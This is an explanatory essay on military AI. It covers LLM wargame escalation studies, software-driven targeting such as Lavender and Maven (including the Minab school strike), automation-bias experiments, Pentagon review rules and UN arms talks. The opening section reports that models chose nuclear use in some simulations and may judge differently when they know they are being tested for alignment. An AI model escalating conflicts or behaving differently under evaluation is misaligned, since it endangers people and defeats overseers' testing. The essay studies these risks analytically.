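The design of a game can change whether AI players escalate. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, placed AI players in a border crisis between two nuclear powers and expected them to escalate. The players instead found ways out of the crisis, and did so again in a second version where one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. The third version also gave that side an explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

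League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, ran each version only a few times. They suspect that the goal made the difference, but their players could also write their own moves, while Payne's picked from a list. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) offer another explanation, which is that the models' training text contains much more about threats and deterrence than about backing down. The simulations in RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* often produced limited escalation and stalemate, which also suggests that Payne's results depend partly on the set-up.

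Running the same game more often will not settle this. League and Dawson compare it to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a precise but wrong answer. Models may also repeat history instead of reasoning. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever else had happened. Models may also behave differently when someone is testing them, which is the problem named in the title of *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026).

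Comparing models with people is a better check. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared them with 107 national security experts, who played through a fictional crisis between the United States and China. According to Jensen and colleagues, the result shows that models can be more aggressive than the experts, and that the models' choices shift when the scenario changes. But experts in a game know that the crisis isn't real. League and Dawson point out that games push human players towards action, and that there is no record of leaders fighting a nuclear war against each other for comparison.

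Simulations are therefore good for finding ways a crisis could go wrong and testing a model before anyone asks it for advice. They can't be used to estimate how likely a real government is to escalate, because a real leader has advisers who disagree, allies to consult and a family living in a target city, and can telephone the enemy and stall.

The argument that automated forces could escalate a conflict still rests on games, stock markets and accidents such as the Patriot's, with no well-documented real example. The lack of examples is only weak reassurance, because few rivals have yet put automated forces close together in peacetime, and the public might not recognise a brief clash between two patrol drones as an automated one. Automated weapons now meet in combat over Ukraine, where interceptors chase Shaheds that fly to stored coordinates. But Russia and Ukraine were already at war, so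 those encounters can't show whether machines would start a war.

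## What human approval amounts to when software proposes the target

A Ukrainian operator who sends an interceptor after a Shahed can see on a screen that the target is a drone. An officer approving an air strike on a house has a harder job, because a picture of the house doesn't show whether the man living there is a fighter. Armed forces have used decision-support systems in Gaza and Iran to help answer such questions. This software proposes or ranks targets for a human to approve, but doesn't fire weapons itself. Under the Pentagon's definitions, a missile aimed at an approved target is therefore at most semi-autonomous, however the target got onto the list.

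### From surveillance data to a list of targets

One of the most detailed public descriptions of such a system is in +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation of an Israeli program for finding members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. According to the magazine, it works roughly like this:

1. The army gathers surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents.
2. Developers give the software the records of people they already believe to be militants, and it learns which features those people share. Examples might be belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months.
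3. The software gives nearly everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a militant.
4. Officers choose a threshold, and everyone who scores above it becomes a potential target.
5. Other software tracks the people on the list and alerts the army when they go home.

Software does much of the finding, fixing and tracking in the kill chain, while people still approve the target, choose a bomb and drop it. People also decide earlier whom to use as examples and where to set the threshold, and each of these decisions affects thousands of targets at once. One source told +972 that the examples included employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not regard as militants. A senior officer said that on days when targets ran out, the army attacked people with lower scores.

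Lowering the score needed to list someone as a target can make the list less accurate. Suppose the threshold is 80, and 5 per cent of the 10,000 people who score above it are not militants. Officers then lower it to 70, which adds another 10,000 people, of whom 30 per cent are not militants. The error rate for the whole list rises from 5 to 17.5 per cent, and the officer who approves the next name may not know that it has risen.

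The American equivalent is the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about it, called its display "Google Earth for war" in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*. She described a map of dots with information such as what is at each location and whether it is friendly. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that one Army corps used Maven with 20 people to match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war.

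### Lavender in Gaza

Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told +972 that the army relied heavily on Lavender in the first weeks of the war that began in October 2023. They said that at its peak the system marked 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. About two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and judged that 90 per cent had links to Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the list without examining the evidence behind each name. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each junior target, checking only that the target was a man. Two said the army accepted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant.

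If the sample's error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it were not militants. The actual rate may have been different, since the army sometimes changed the threshold.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this account. In a reply to the Guardian, which had early access to the officers' testimony, the IDF wrote that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or to try to predict whether someone is one. It called the program a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack, and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

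The first part of that denial is hard to reconcile with footage, obtained by +972, of a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University. In it, the head of an army AI centre described software that ranks people by their resemblance to known militants, and said that the army sets a threshold for attack. He also said that people make the final decision. As for the second part, a directive requiring an independent check is not evidence that analysts always carried one out.

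The Washington Post later interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the systems. Its investigation, which the NZ Herald reprinted, supports the description of Lavender's scores but gives a more mixed picture of how targets were checked. Vetting a target took from three minutes to five hours. The army had required two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a prediction by Lavender, and cut this to one when the war began. At times soldiers confirmed only that the target was male, or confirmed nothing at all. Kahn and colleagues cite this investigation for their view that early reports of approvals within seconds were probably wrong, but it seems better evidence that practice varied a great deal.

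RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* cautions that outsiders can't fully judge the claims without access to the army's systems, but suggests that the evidence points to speed more than accuracy.

The haste in Gaza differs from that on a ship under missile attack because the target, a house, doesn't move. The Post reported that about 300 soldiers staffed the army's target centre early in the war. If 300 people had done nothing but check Lavender's 37,000 names, they would have needed about 40 minutes at 20 seconds a name, or 77 eight-hour days at five hours a name. A thorough check was therefore possible, but it would have meant far fewer strikes each day. The officer who described the 20-second checks said his superiors kept demanding more targets.

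Even checking that the target was a man would catch some mistakes. Lavender identified people partly by their phones, and Gazans often passed phones on. If a militant had given his phone to his wife, an officer who heard her voice would reject the target, but the officer would approve it if the phone had gone to the militant's son or brother.

Software also informed judgements about proportionality. One soldier told the Post that his unit estimated how full the buildings in a district were by counting the phones connected to a nearby mast and dividing by the usual population. A building showed green at 25 per cent or less, and a commander could then decide whether to bomb it. Suppose 1,000 people normally live in a district, 400 are still there, and half of those are children without phones. The estimate would be 20 per cent, so the buildings would show green, although the true figure is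 40 per cent. The commander would make the judgement the law requires using an estimate that left out half the civilians. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four Israeli digital tools used faulty data and inexact approximations.

### Maven and the war against Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, a Washington Institute analysis by a US Air Force officer, reports that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. Maven combined the intelligence and ranked the targets, using Anthropic's Claude as an extra layer of reasoning. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that senior officials said Maven also helped choose the weapons.

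Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said in March that AI tools could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days. He added that humans would "always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to DefenseScoop.

A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but officers may have had longer than that to approve each strike, because many of them can work at the same time and planners had presumably prepared many of the targets before the war. Cooper did not say how long the final decisions took or what the people making them looked at.

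On the first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, and at least 123 of the dead were children (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, although members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). Most of the public information comes from officials speaking anonymously.

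The Chinese broadcaster CCTV summarised the explanation given in American reporting from September. Intelligence staff had listed the site as military years earlier. By 2018, commercial satellite images showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main target database. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the war, expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying faults in the intelligence.

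Commentators have disagreed about whether to blame AI. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) attributes the view in its title to former military officials. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) has the opposite view in its title, but the Bloomberg investigation it summarises listed reliance on AI as one of several causes, along with old images, poor intelligence and staff cuts. These accounts are mostly compatible, because people let the database go out of date and some of them then assumed that the software would detect this.

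EconoTimes, citing Bloomberg, reports that Maven recommended the site as a target. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human made the final decision. If both are right, the strike had the human approval that American policy calls for, and whoever approved it missed a mistake that a recent satellite image would have revealed. Petrov telephoned the radar operators for evidence from outside the system he was checking, but nobody seems to have sought such evidence for Minab.

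Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Software may well be good at comparing old records with new images, but staff who assume it catches everything may stop checking for themselves.

### Automation bias in experiments

Psychologists divide automation bias into errors of commission, in which a person follows a machine's bad advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. An officer who approves a civilian as a target because of a high Lavender score makes the first kind of error, and staff who waited for Maven to flag an outdated record made the second. The Patriot crews of 2003 are the usual military example of too much trust. The opposite mistake, rejecting good advice, is called algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues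 cite the *Vincennes* as an example, saying that its combat system had correctly identified the airliner.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023) also tested how people respond to such advice. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, published in a journal in 2024, reports their experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds, they classified ten aircraft in partly hidden pictures, with seven or ten seconds for each. They then received advice and could change their answer.

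The advice came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and made the advice right or wrong at random. These combinations gave eight conditions, and participants in a ninth got no advice.

Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the rate varied with their knowledge and experience of AI. In the researchers' statistical model, it was 20 per cent for people with the least background, peaked at 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest the peak occurs because a little knowledge makes people overconfident. The pattern resembles Horowitz's theory of how trust in a technology changes over time, but the study compared different people at one moment.

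These percentages measure reliance, not error, because they include people who switched from a wrong answer to a right one. In the practice rounds, participants were right only 53 per cent of the time, barely better than a coin toss. Someone who is guessing has good reason to rely on an algorithm described as extensively tested, so some of the switching was sensible.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were also aged 25 or under and had attended university. On the easier pictures, where participants could check the advice for themselves, the cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of rounds with AI advice, and the civilians in 9 per cent. About half of that advice was correct. For the rounds with bad advice, the researchers' model estimates rates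 of about 8 per cent for the cadets and 18 per cent for the civilians.

The cadets also paid more attention to whether the adviser had been well tested than to whether it was human. The researchers think military training may explain this encouraging result. But the cadets were already better at the task, getting 77 per cent correct in practice, and the civilians took part in 2022, when most people had less experience of AI.

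The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds. That figure is probably misleading. It is based on a number of rounds close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice, so it appears to include rounds in which people's first answer was already right and they had no reason to change it.

Approving real targets differs from this task in ways that probably make automation bias worse. The experiment's advice was wrong half the time, while Lavender was reportedly right nine times in ten, and earlier research found that people make more automation bias errors when a machine is consistently accurate. In the experiment, no superior was demanding more aircraft. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, the kind that reportedly contributed to the Minab strike. Officers may also follow the software without being biased if commanders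 tell them to treat its output as an order, as +972's sources described. Kahn and colleagues make a similar point about procedures that call for too much trust in an algorithm.

### Whether a hasty approval is still a human decision

Critics argue that a system is effectively autonomous if a person approves its targets in seconds. The officer with 20 seconds per target said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a Washington hearing in September warned that AI may propose targets faster than people can authenticate them. On this view, approval is meaningful only if the person could realistically have said no. Somebody who sees only the software's conclusion has little basis for refusing, however long they look at it.

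The other side can reply that a human veto provides safeguards that a weapon without an operator lacks. It catches some errors, as the check for a man presumably did, and gives an army a chance to stop. Officers who learn that earlier targets were wrong can refuse later ones, while a drone with no communications link goes on attacking. An officer who approves a target can also be held responsible, which software cannot. Lawfare places responsibility for Minab on the Pentagon and cites earlier mistaken American strikes, including one that killed at least 42 people at an Afghan medical facility in 2015.

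Targeting can also go wrong when humans do it slowly, as in the 2021 Kabul strike. One of +972's sources preferred the machine because he trusted statistics more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before.

The argument about responsibility is weaker than the one about errors. It makes little sense to blame an officer for approving a wrong name when the officer was ordered to approve names in 20 seconds. The commanders who set the time limit and the threshold made the more important decisions, and an inquiry that examines only the final approval will miss them. The chance to stop also matters only if somebody uses it. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, points out that no rule requires the Pentagon to pause or allow an independent audit after grave harm to civilians.

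Anthropic's terms ruled out lethal autonomous warfare, so Claude's role in Maven seems compatible with them only if the human approvals were real decisions.

One obvious measure of human approval is how often officers reject the software's proposals, but neither Israel nor the United States appears to have published this figure. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war, about as many as American forces struck. These may not be the same targets, so the similar totals don't establish that officers approved nearly everything.

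A rejection rate alone would not show how carefully officers review proposals, because a low rate could result from either careless officers or excellent software. The table shows four hypothetical officers who each receive 1,000 proposals, 100 of them wrong. The second officer rejects only the wrong targets who are women, assumed here to number 30.

| Officer | Proposals rejected | Wrong targets caught | Share of approved targets that are wrong |
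|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| Checks only that the target is a man | 30 | 30 | 7.2% |
| Rejects one in ten at random | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Examines the evidence | 100 | 80 | 2.2% |

Two officers can have the same rejection rate even if only one of them is good at catching errors. To tell them apart, an army could secretly add proposals it knows to be wrong, stop them before any strike, and count how many each officer catches. It could also vary the time allowed. If officers with 20 seconds caught almost none of the planted errors and officers with 20 minutes caught most, the critics would be right about the hasty approvals and the defenders about the slower ones. An army could publish these results without revealing any real targets.

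Records of who died would test the whole process, including the software. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, looked at early American experiments with AI targeting in Somalia. It found that civilian harm increased when AI was introduced, and found no evidence that AI had reduced it. That counts against the claim that these tools have made strikes more precise, but it doesn't show that AI caused the increase, since the number of strikes or the rules for approving them may have changed too.

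## What armed forces need before they can delegate the decision

An army that stopped asking officers to approve each target would still need people to label the pictures the software learns from, build the drones, write down what they may attack, check that the weapon is lawful, train the crews and answer for mistakes. Some of this work is needed for the weapon to function. The rest protects civilians and friendly troops, and a government that is losing a war may decide to do without it.

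### Data, updates and factories

Ukraine has more footage than it can easily label. Reuters reported in December 2024 that OCHI, a Ukrainian system that collects video from more than 15,000 drone crews, had stored two million hours of it. Labelling one frame from every minute would mean labelling 120 million frames, which at ten seconds each would take about 170 people working full time for a year. An army at peace has too little useful footage, because most of what it records shows its own exercises on its own training grounds.

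Armed forces also have to update the software as the enemy adapts. Before a weapon enters service, the Department of Defense requires proof that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. But if a change takes the weapon substantially outside what senior officials approved, they must approve it again, once before development and once before fielding. Retraining a network on last month's footage would usually need only new tests, while adding a new kind of target might need both approvals. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that the Pentagon's procedures for writing software with AI took effect on 8 September. These procedures could speed up updates if they apply to weapons.

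Armed forces need mass production to fight a war with such weapons, but not to delegate a single attack. Ten quadcopters were enough near Bakhmut. Ukraine already builds drones in very large numbers, and the United States is reorganising to do the same. Williams (2026) reports in *Under new management* that in the summer Hegseth created a single manager for uncrewed systems. On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a plan for the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027. Its mission includes "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive weapons with cheap ones.

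### Rules that a machine can follow

Rules of engagement are orders about when soldiers may use force. Aegis crews can write some of theirs into software because a radar measures what the rules refer to, such as a missile's speed and direction. Other rules depend on interpretation, such as the one that lets American soldiers fire at someone who shows "hostile intent". To automate that rule, a programmer would have to specify which measurements count as hostile intent.

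Early in 2025, President Trump eased limits on American raids and airstrikes. The change allowed forces to attack a wider range of people than the senior leaders of terrorist organisations, according to The Hill's *Hegseth confirms report on Trump easing rules on military raids, airstrikes*. Human crews and analysts could apply the new rule as soon as they had read it, but a fully autonomous drone could not, because no camera can detect whether somebody is a junior member of an organisation.

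An army can draw a boundary and let the weapon attack whatever it detects inside, as the Ukrainians reportedly did near Bakhmut. The Pentagon's directive requires limits on both time and area. A weapon that can't finish its attack within those limits must stop or get further input from an operator, and without a radio link it can only stop. Staying inside the area also depends on accurate navigation. A drone that navigates by images of the ground could mistake one village for another and attack outside the permitted area without its software detecting a violation.

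### Commanders, lawyers and crews

The captain of an Aegis ship is responsible for what its automatic rules do, but making someone responsible doesn't guarantee that they will face consequences. In December 2021 the Pentagon announced that it would punish nobody for the drone strike that had killed ten civilians in Kabul, although people had made every decision. Commanders may refuse to launch a weapon they can't predict if they expect to be blamed, or launch it too readily if they expect no consequences.

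Lawyers have to examine the weapon before anyone uses it. Article 36 of a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions obliges countries that have joined it, including Russia and Ukraine, to determine whether a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined but conducts similar reviews, and its directive requires a preliminary one before development and a full one before fielding. A lawyer can assume that a rifle will work much the same in the next war, but whether a weapon that recognises its own targets is legal depends on how often it mistakes civilians for fighters in the place where it is used, which the testers may not know.

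Full autonomy reduces the need for pilots, but somebody still has to know the weapon well enough to recognise when not to launch it. The lieutenant who had to judge whether the Tornado was a threat in 2003 had just finished training. The Pentagon now wants more specialists, and the planners of the new command were due to give the armed services instructions on robotics career fields by 4 December.

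### Why some forces adopt new weapons faster

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Horowitz argued that the spread of a major military innovation depends on how much each unit costs and how much an organisation must change to use it. Costs are lower when civilian industry makes similar technology. Change is easier for organisations that are young, spend money on experiments and don't define their purpose by a single way of fighting.

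Aircraft carriers are expensive and require a navy to change a great deal, so few navies mastered them. The British navy pioneered them but long treated their aircraft mainly as support for its battleships. Suicide bombing is cheap but hard for an established group to adopt. Horowitz found that newer groups took it up more readily, while the Provisional IRA, which had settled methods, did not adopt it.

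This theory predicts that terminal guidance will spread quickly, because it is cheap and an operator still picks the target. It predicts slower adoption of fully autonomous drones, which may cost no more but require commanders to write their decisions down in advance and give up the chance to change them. Full autonomy has in fact spread more slowly in Ukraine. Ukraine also set up a separate branch for uncrewed systems in 2024, which fits Horowitz's emphasis on young organisations.

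Horowitz's theory has more trouble explaining Russia, whose army is old and hierarchical but was launching the volunteer-designed Molniya in large numbers within 16 months of the drone's first reported use in combat. The theory seems to explain armies in peacetime better than one that is losing soldiers every day because of its old methods. The United States has money and a large civilian technology industry, so according to the theory its main obstacle should be organisational. Hegseth seems to agree, since he is building a new command.

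Jon Lindsay, a political scientist at Georgia Tech, was more doubtful about what automation could do once an army had adopted it. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), he treated AI as a way to make predictions with few resources. A useful prediction needs data that resembles the new case and a judgement about which results are good and which mistakes are worst. Businesses get both from institutions. Laws, contracts and common standards make customers fairly predictable, and profit measures success. Enemies have few institutions in common and try to mislead each other. Lindsay therefore expected automation to work best where an armed force resembles a business, as in supply and administration, and to make human judgement more important elsewhere.

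A made-up example shows the difference between prediction and judgement. A commander counts destroying a military vehicle as a gain of 1 and hitting a civilian one as a loss of 20. If the software estimates a probability p that a vehicle is military, an attack is worthwhile only when p is greater than 20(1 − p), or above about 95 per cent. If the commander counts the civilian loss as 4, the threshold falls to 80 per cent. Better software improves the estimate of p, but a person has to choose how heavily to count the civilian loss.

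Most of the systems Ukraine uses in large numbers support Lindsay's argument. The operator of a drone with terminal guidance supplies the judgement by picking the target. An interceptor over Kharkiv has a fairly clear task, since most drones approaching the city are Russian. Ukraine has also built an institution of the kind Lindsay thought war lacked. Its drone units upload video of their hits and earn points, which they can exchange for equipment. The videos provide confirmed examples of targets, and the government awards more points for the kinds of target it most wants destroyed. But the points measure only success against the enemy, so they supply half of the judgement in the example above.

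The scheme also weakens Lindsay's argument, because Ukraine created it in a few years during the war. The attacks near Bakhmut and in Zaporizhzhia are weaker evidence against him. They show that an army may delegate without clear data or careful judgement, but he was writing about when automation works, and nobody has shown that it worked well there. Horowitz took a similar view in 2026, writing that psychology and organisational behaviour would shape the use of AI more than the technology would.

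### The Pentagon's approval process

Under Directive 3000.09, most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. The officials check that the weapon stays within its limits, that its design accounts for risks to people and things it should not hit, and that testing covered what an enemy might do.

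Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review, and so are supervised weapons that defend ships, bases, vehicles or drones, if they select only equipment as targets. A weapon that selects people as targets by itself therefore needs the review even if an operator is watching, unless the deputy secretary of defense waives it for urgent military need.

The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not define the phrase. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), crews need controls they can readily understand and training in how the weapon behaves in realistic conditions to support that judgement. Nobody has to see the target, and officials could in principle approve a drone that nobody can call back after launch if they thought the commander's decision to launch it involved enough judgement.

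It is unclear whether the review has ever stopped a weapon. Around the time of the 2023 revision, Breaking Defense quoted a Pentagon statement implying that no weapon had yet been required to go through it, either because none had met the criteria or because officials had waived the review. Later that year a spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

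The White House gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. That deadline passed on 3 September 2026, and no new version appears to have been made public by early December. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the directive now has a fixed revision cycle for the first time. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator and former Marine, warned Hegseth in June against a hasty rewrite. He argued that an enemy might cause a poorly tested American weapon to kill civilians in an allied country so that the ally would restrict American bases or flights. That risk gives even a government that cares mainly about military power a reason to test thoroughly.

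In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen and Horowitz assessed the White House order in separate essays. Horowitz saw more continuity than change in the order and thought updating the directive made sense. He approved of keeping commanders responsible, but warned that this works only if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks. Nguyen, a former National Security Agency official, wanted Congress to put the revised weapons rules into law.

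The Senate Armed Services Committee had already drafted a law of this kind in June, based largely on the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (Coons and Reed, 2026). According to Arms Control Today, the draft would make the existing review a legal requirement. Weapons would also have to allow supervision, intervention and manual control, and keep records of how they selected targets. Read strictly, these requirements would exclude a drone that nobody can call off, although the draft also directs the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy. The House version would give the Pentagon more discretion. The Senate draft relies on the Pentagon's independent testing office, whose budget the Pentagon wanted to cut by two-thirds.

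### Ukraine, Russia, China and Israel

Ukraine's stated policy is still that a human remains in the decision to attack, despite the tests of independent target selection that Fedorov acknowledged.

Russia's delegate told a United Nations meeting in September 2026 that existing law fully applies to weapons with AI and that there were no convincing arguments for new restrictions (*Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, automatic transcript). He called human control important but wanted each state to decide what form it takes. Russia could then count the choice of a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia as human control. He also said that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war, but no published error rates support this.

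At the same meeting, China said it supported developing rules within the CCW by consensus. In a 2022 paper, it had proposed banning only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, meaning those that are lethal, operate without human intervention throughout, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Hardly any weapon would meet all five conditions, since any weapon with an off switch would be exempt.

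Israel maintains that people make the final decision when its targeting software proposes a person as a target. Two European diplomats cited in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) said Israel opposed binding international rules in November.

### The talks in Geneva

A group of government experts adopted a report on autonomous weapons by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon and confirms that the law of war applies to these weapons. It calls for human judgement and control, and for measures to reduce risk and keep people accountable. The experts called these "elements of an instrument" and left open whether the instrument would be binding.

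Austria's delegate was more critical, saying that a few countries had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. The delegate argued that another round of discussion would not settle the remaining issues, and asked for negotiations on a binding protocol.

The CCW's review conference ended on 21 November without an agreement to negotiate rules. Its members will "elaborate" a possible agreement, and the experts will report back in 2028. The treaty's 128 members decide by consensus, so one country can block any decision (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Russia blocked formal negotiations all week, while the United States proposed five more years of talks on voluntary guidelines. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating rules, but some of the countries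 that wanted rules softened their demands in the final hours because they feared getting nothing.

Supporters of a treaty argue that the weapons will soon be too common to regulate and that, without shared rules, each country will interpret the law to suit itself. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, wanted negotiations under way by the end of 2026, and the International Committee of the Red Cross asked for binding rules within a year. Britain, Japan, South Korea, Turkey, the United States and Israel reportedly resisted binding rules. Britain argues publicly that the work should stay within the CCW and rest on the existing law of war. France and Germany took positions in between. France proposed a document with binding and non-binding parts, and maintains that a human must stay in the decision-making loop, according to Al-Monitor's *'A moral red line'?* (2026).

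The law already forbids attacks on civilians with any weapon, but it doesn't specify how much a commander must know before launching a weapon that will choose its own target. National policies differ most on this question. A treaty could set a standard, though compliance would still be hard to verify.

Willing countries could also negotiate outside the CCW, as they did for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. A mine is arguably the simplest autonomous weapon, since it explodes when someone steps on it. The United States, Russia and China never joined the mine ban, and they probably wouldn't join a treaty on autonomous weapons either.

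### What a government under pressure could drop

Armed forces need data and factories before they can delegate the decision, and orders can't replace either. A government can't train a network to recognise a vehicle that nobody has filmed, or launch drones it hasn't built. An order also can't make software able to judge whether a man in a field is a fighter, but the government can stop requiring that judgement and let the weapon attack anyone inside a boundary.

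Armed forces can choose whether to require human approval, senior review and legal review, because a weapon works just as well mechanically without them. The Pentagon's directive already includes a waiver, and Trump loosened the rules on airstrikes without any new technology. Treaties last somewhat longer, but in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the Mine Ban Treaty because they feared Russia.

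Testing and training are easy to cut because the resulting mistakes appear later, in combat. Some of the pressure to hurry is reasonable. In *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, Vincent (2026) reports that a spokesperson for the American counter-drone task force said it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat". In *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, Vincent (2026) reports that in November Hegseth reissued guidance meant to shorten the approval of weapons that shoot down drones, this time as a "corrected copy". Speed is easier to justify when the target is a drone than when it is a person, although the Patriot crews who killed three airmen in 2003 were also defending against machines.

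Pressure doesn't always lead a government to abandon such rules. Ukraine has been fighting for its survival for nearly five years, with too few soldiers and constant jamming, and it still officially requires a human decision. It keeps the rule because it depends on allies who care about it, and because its operators often choose better targets than software would. If either reason weakened, the government could change the policy in a day, and many of its drones already carry much of the software they would need.
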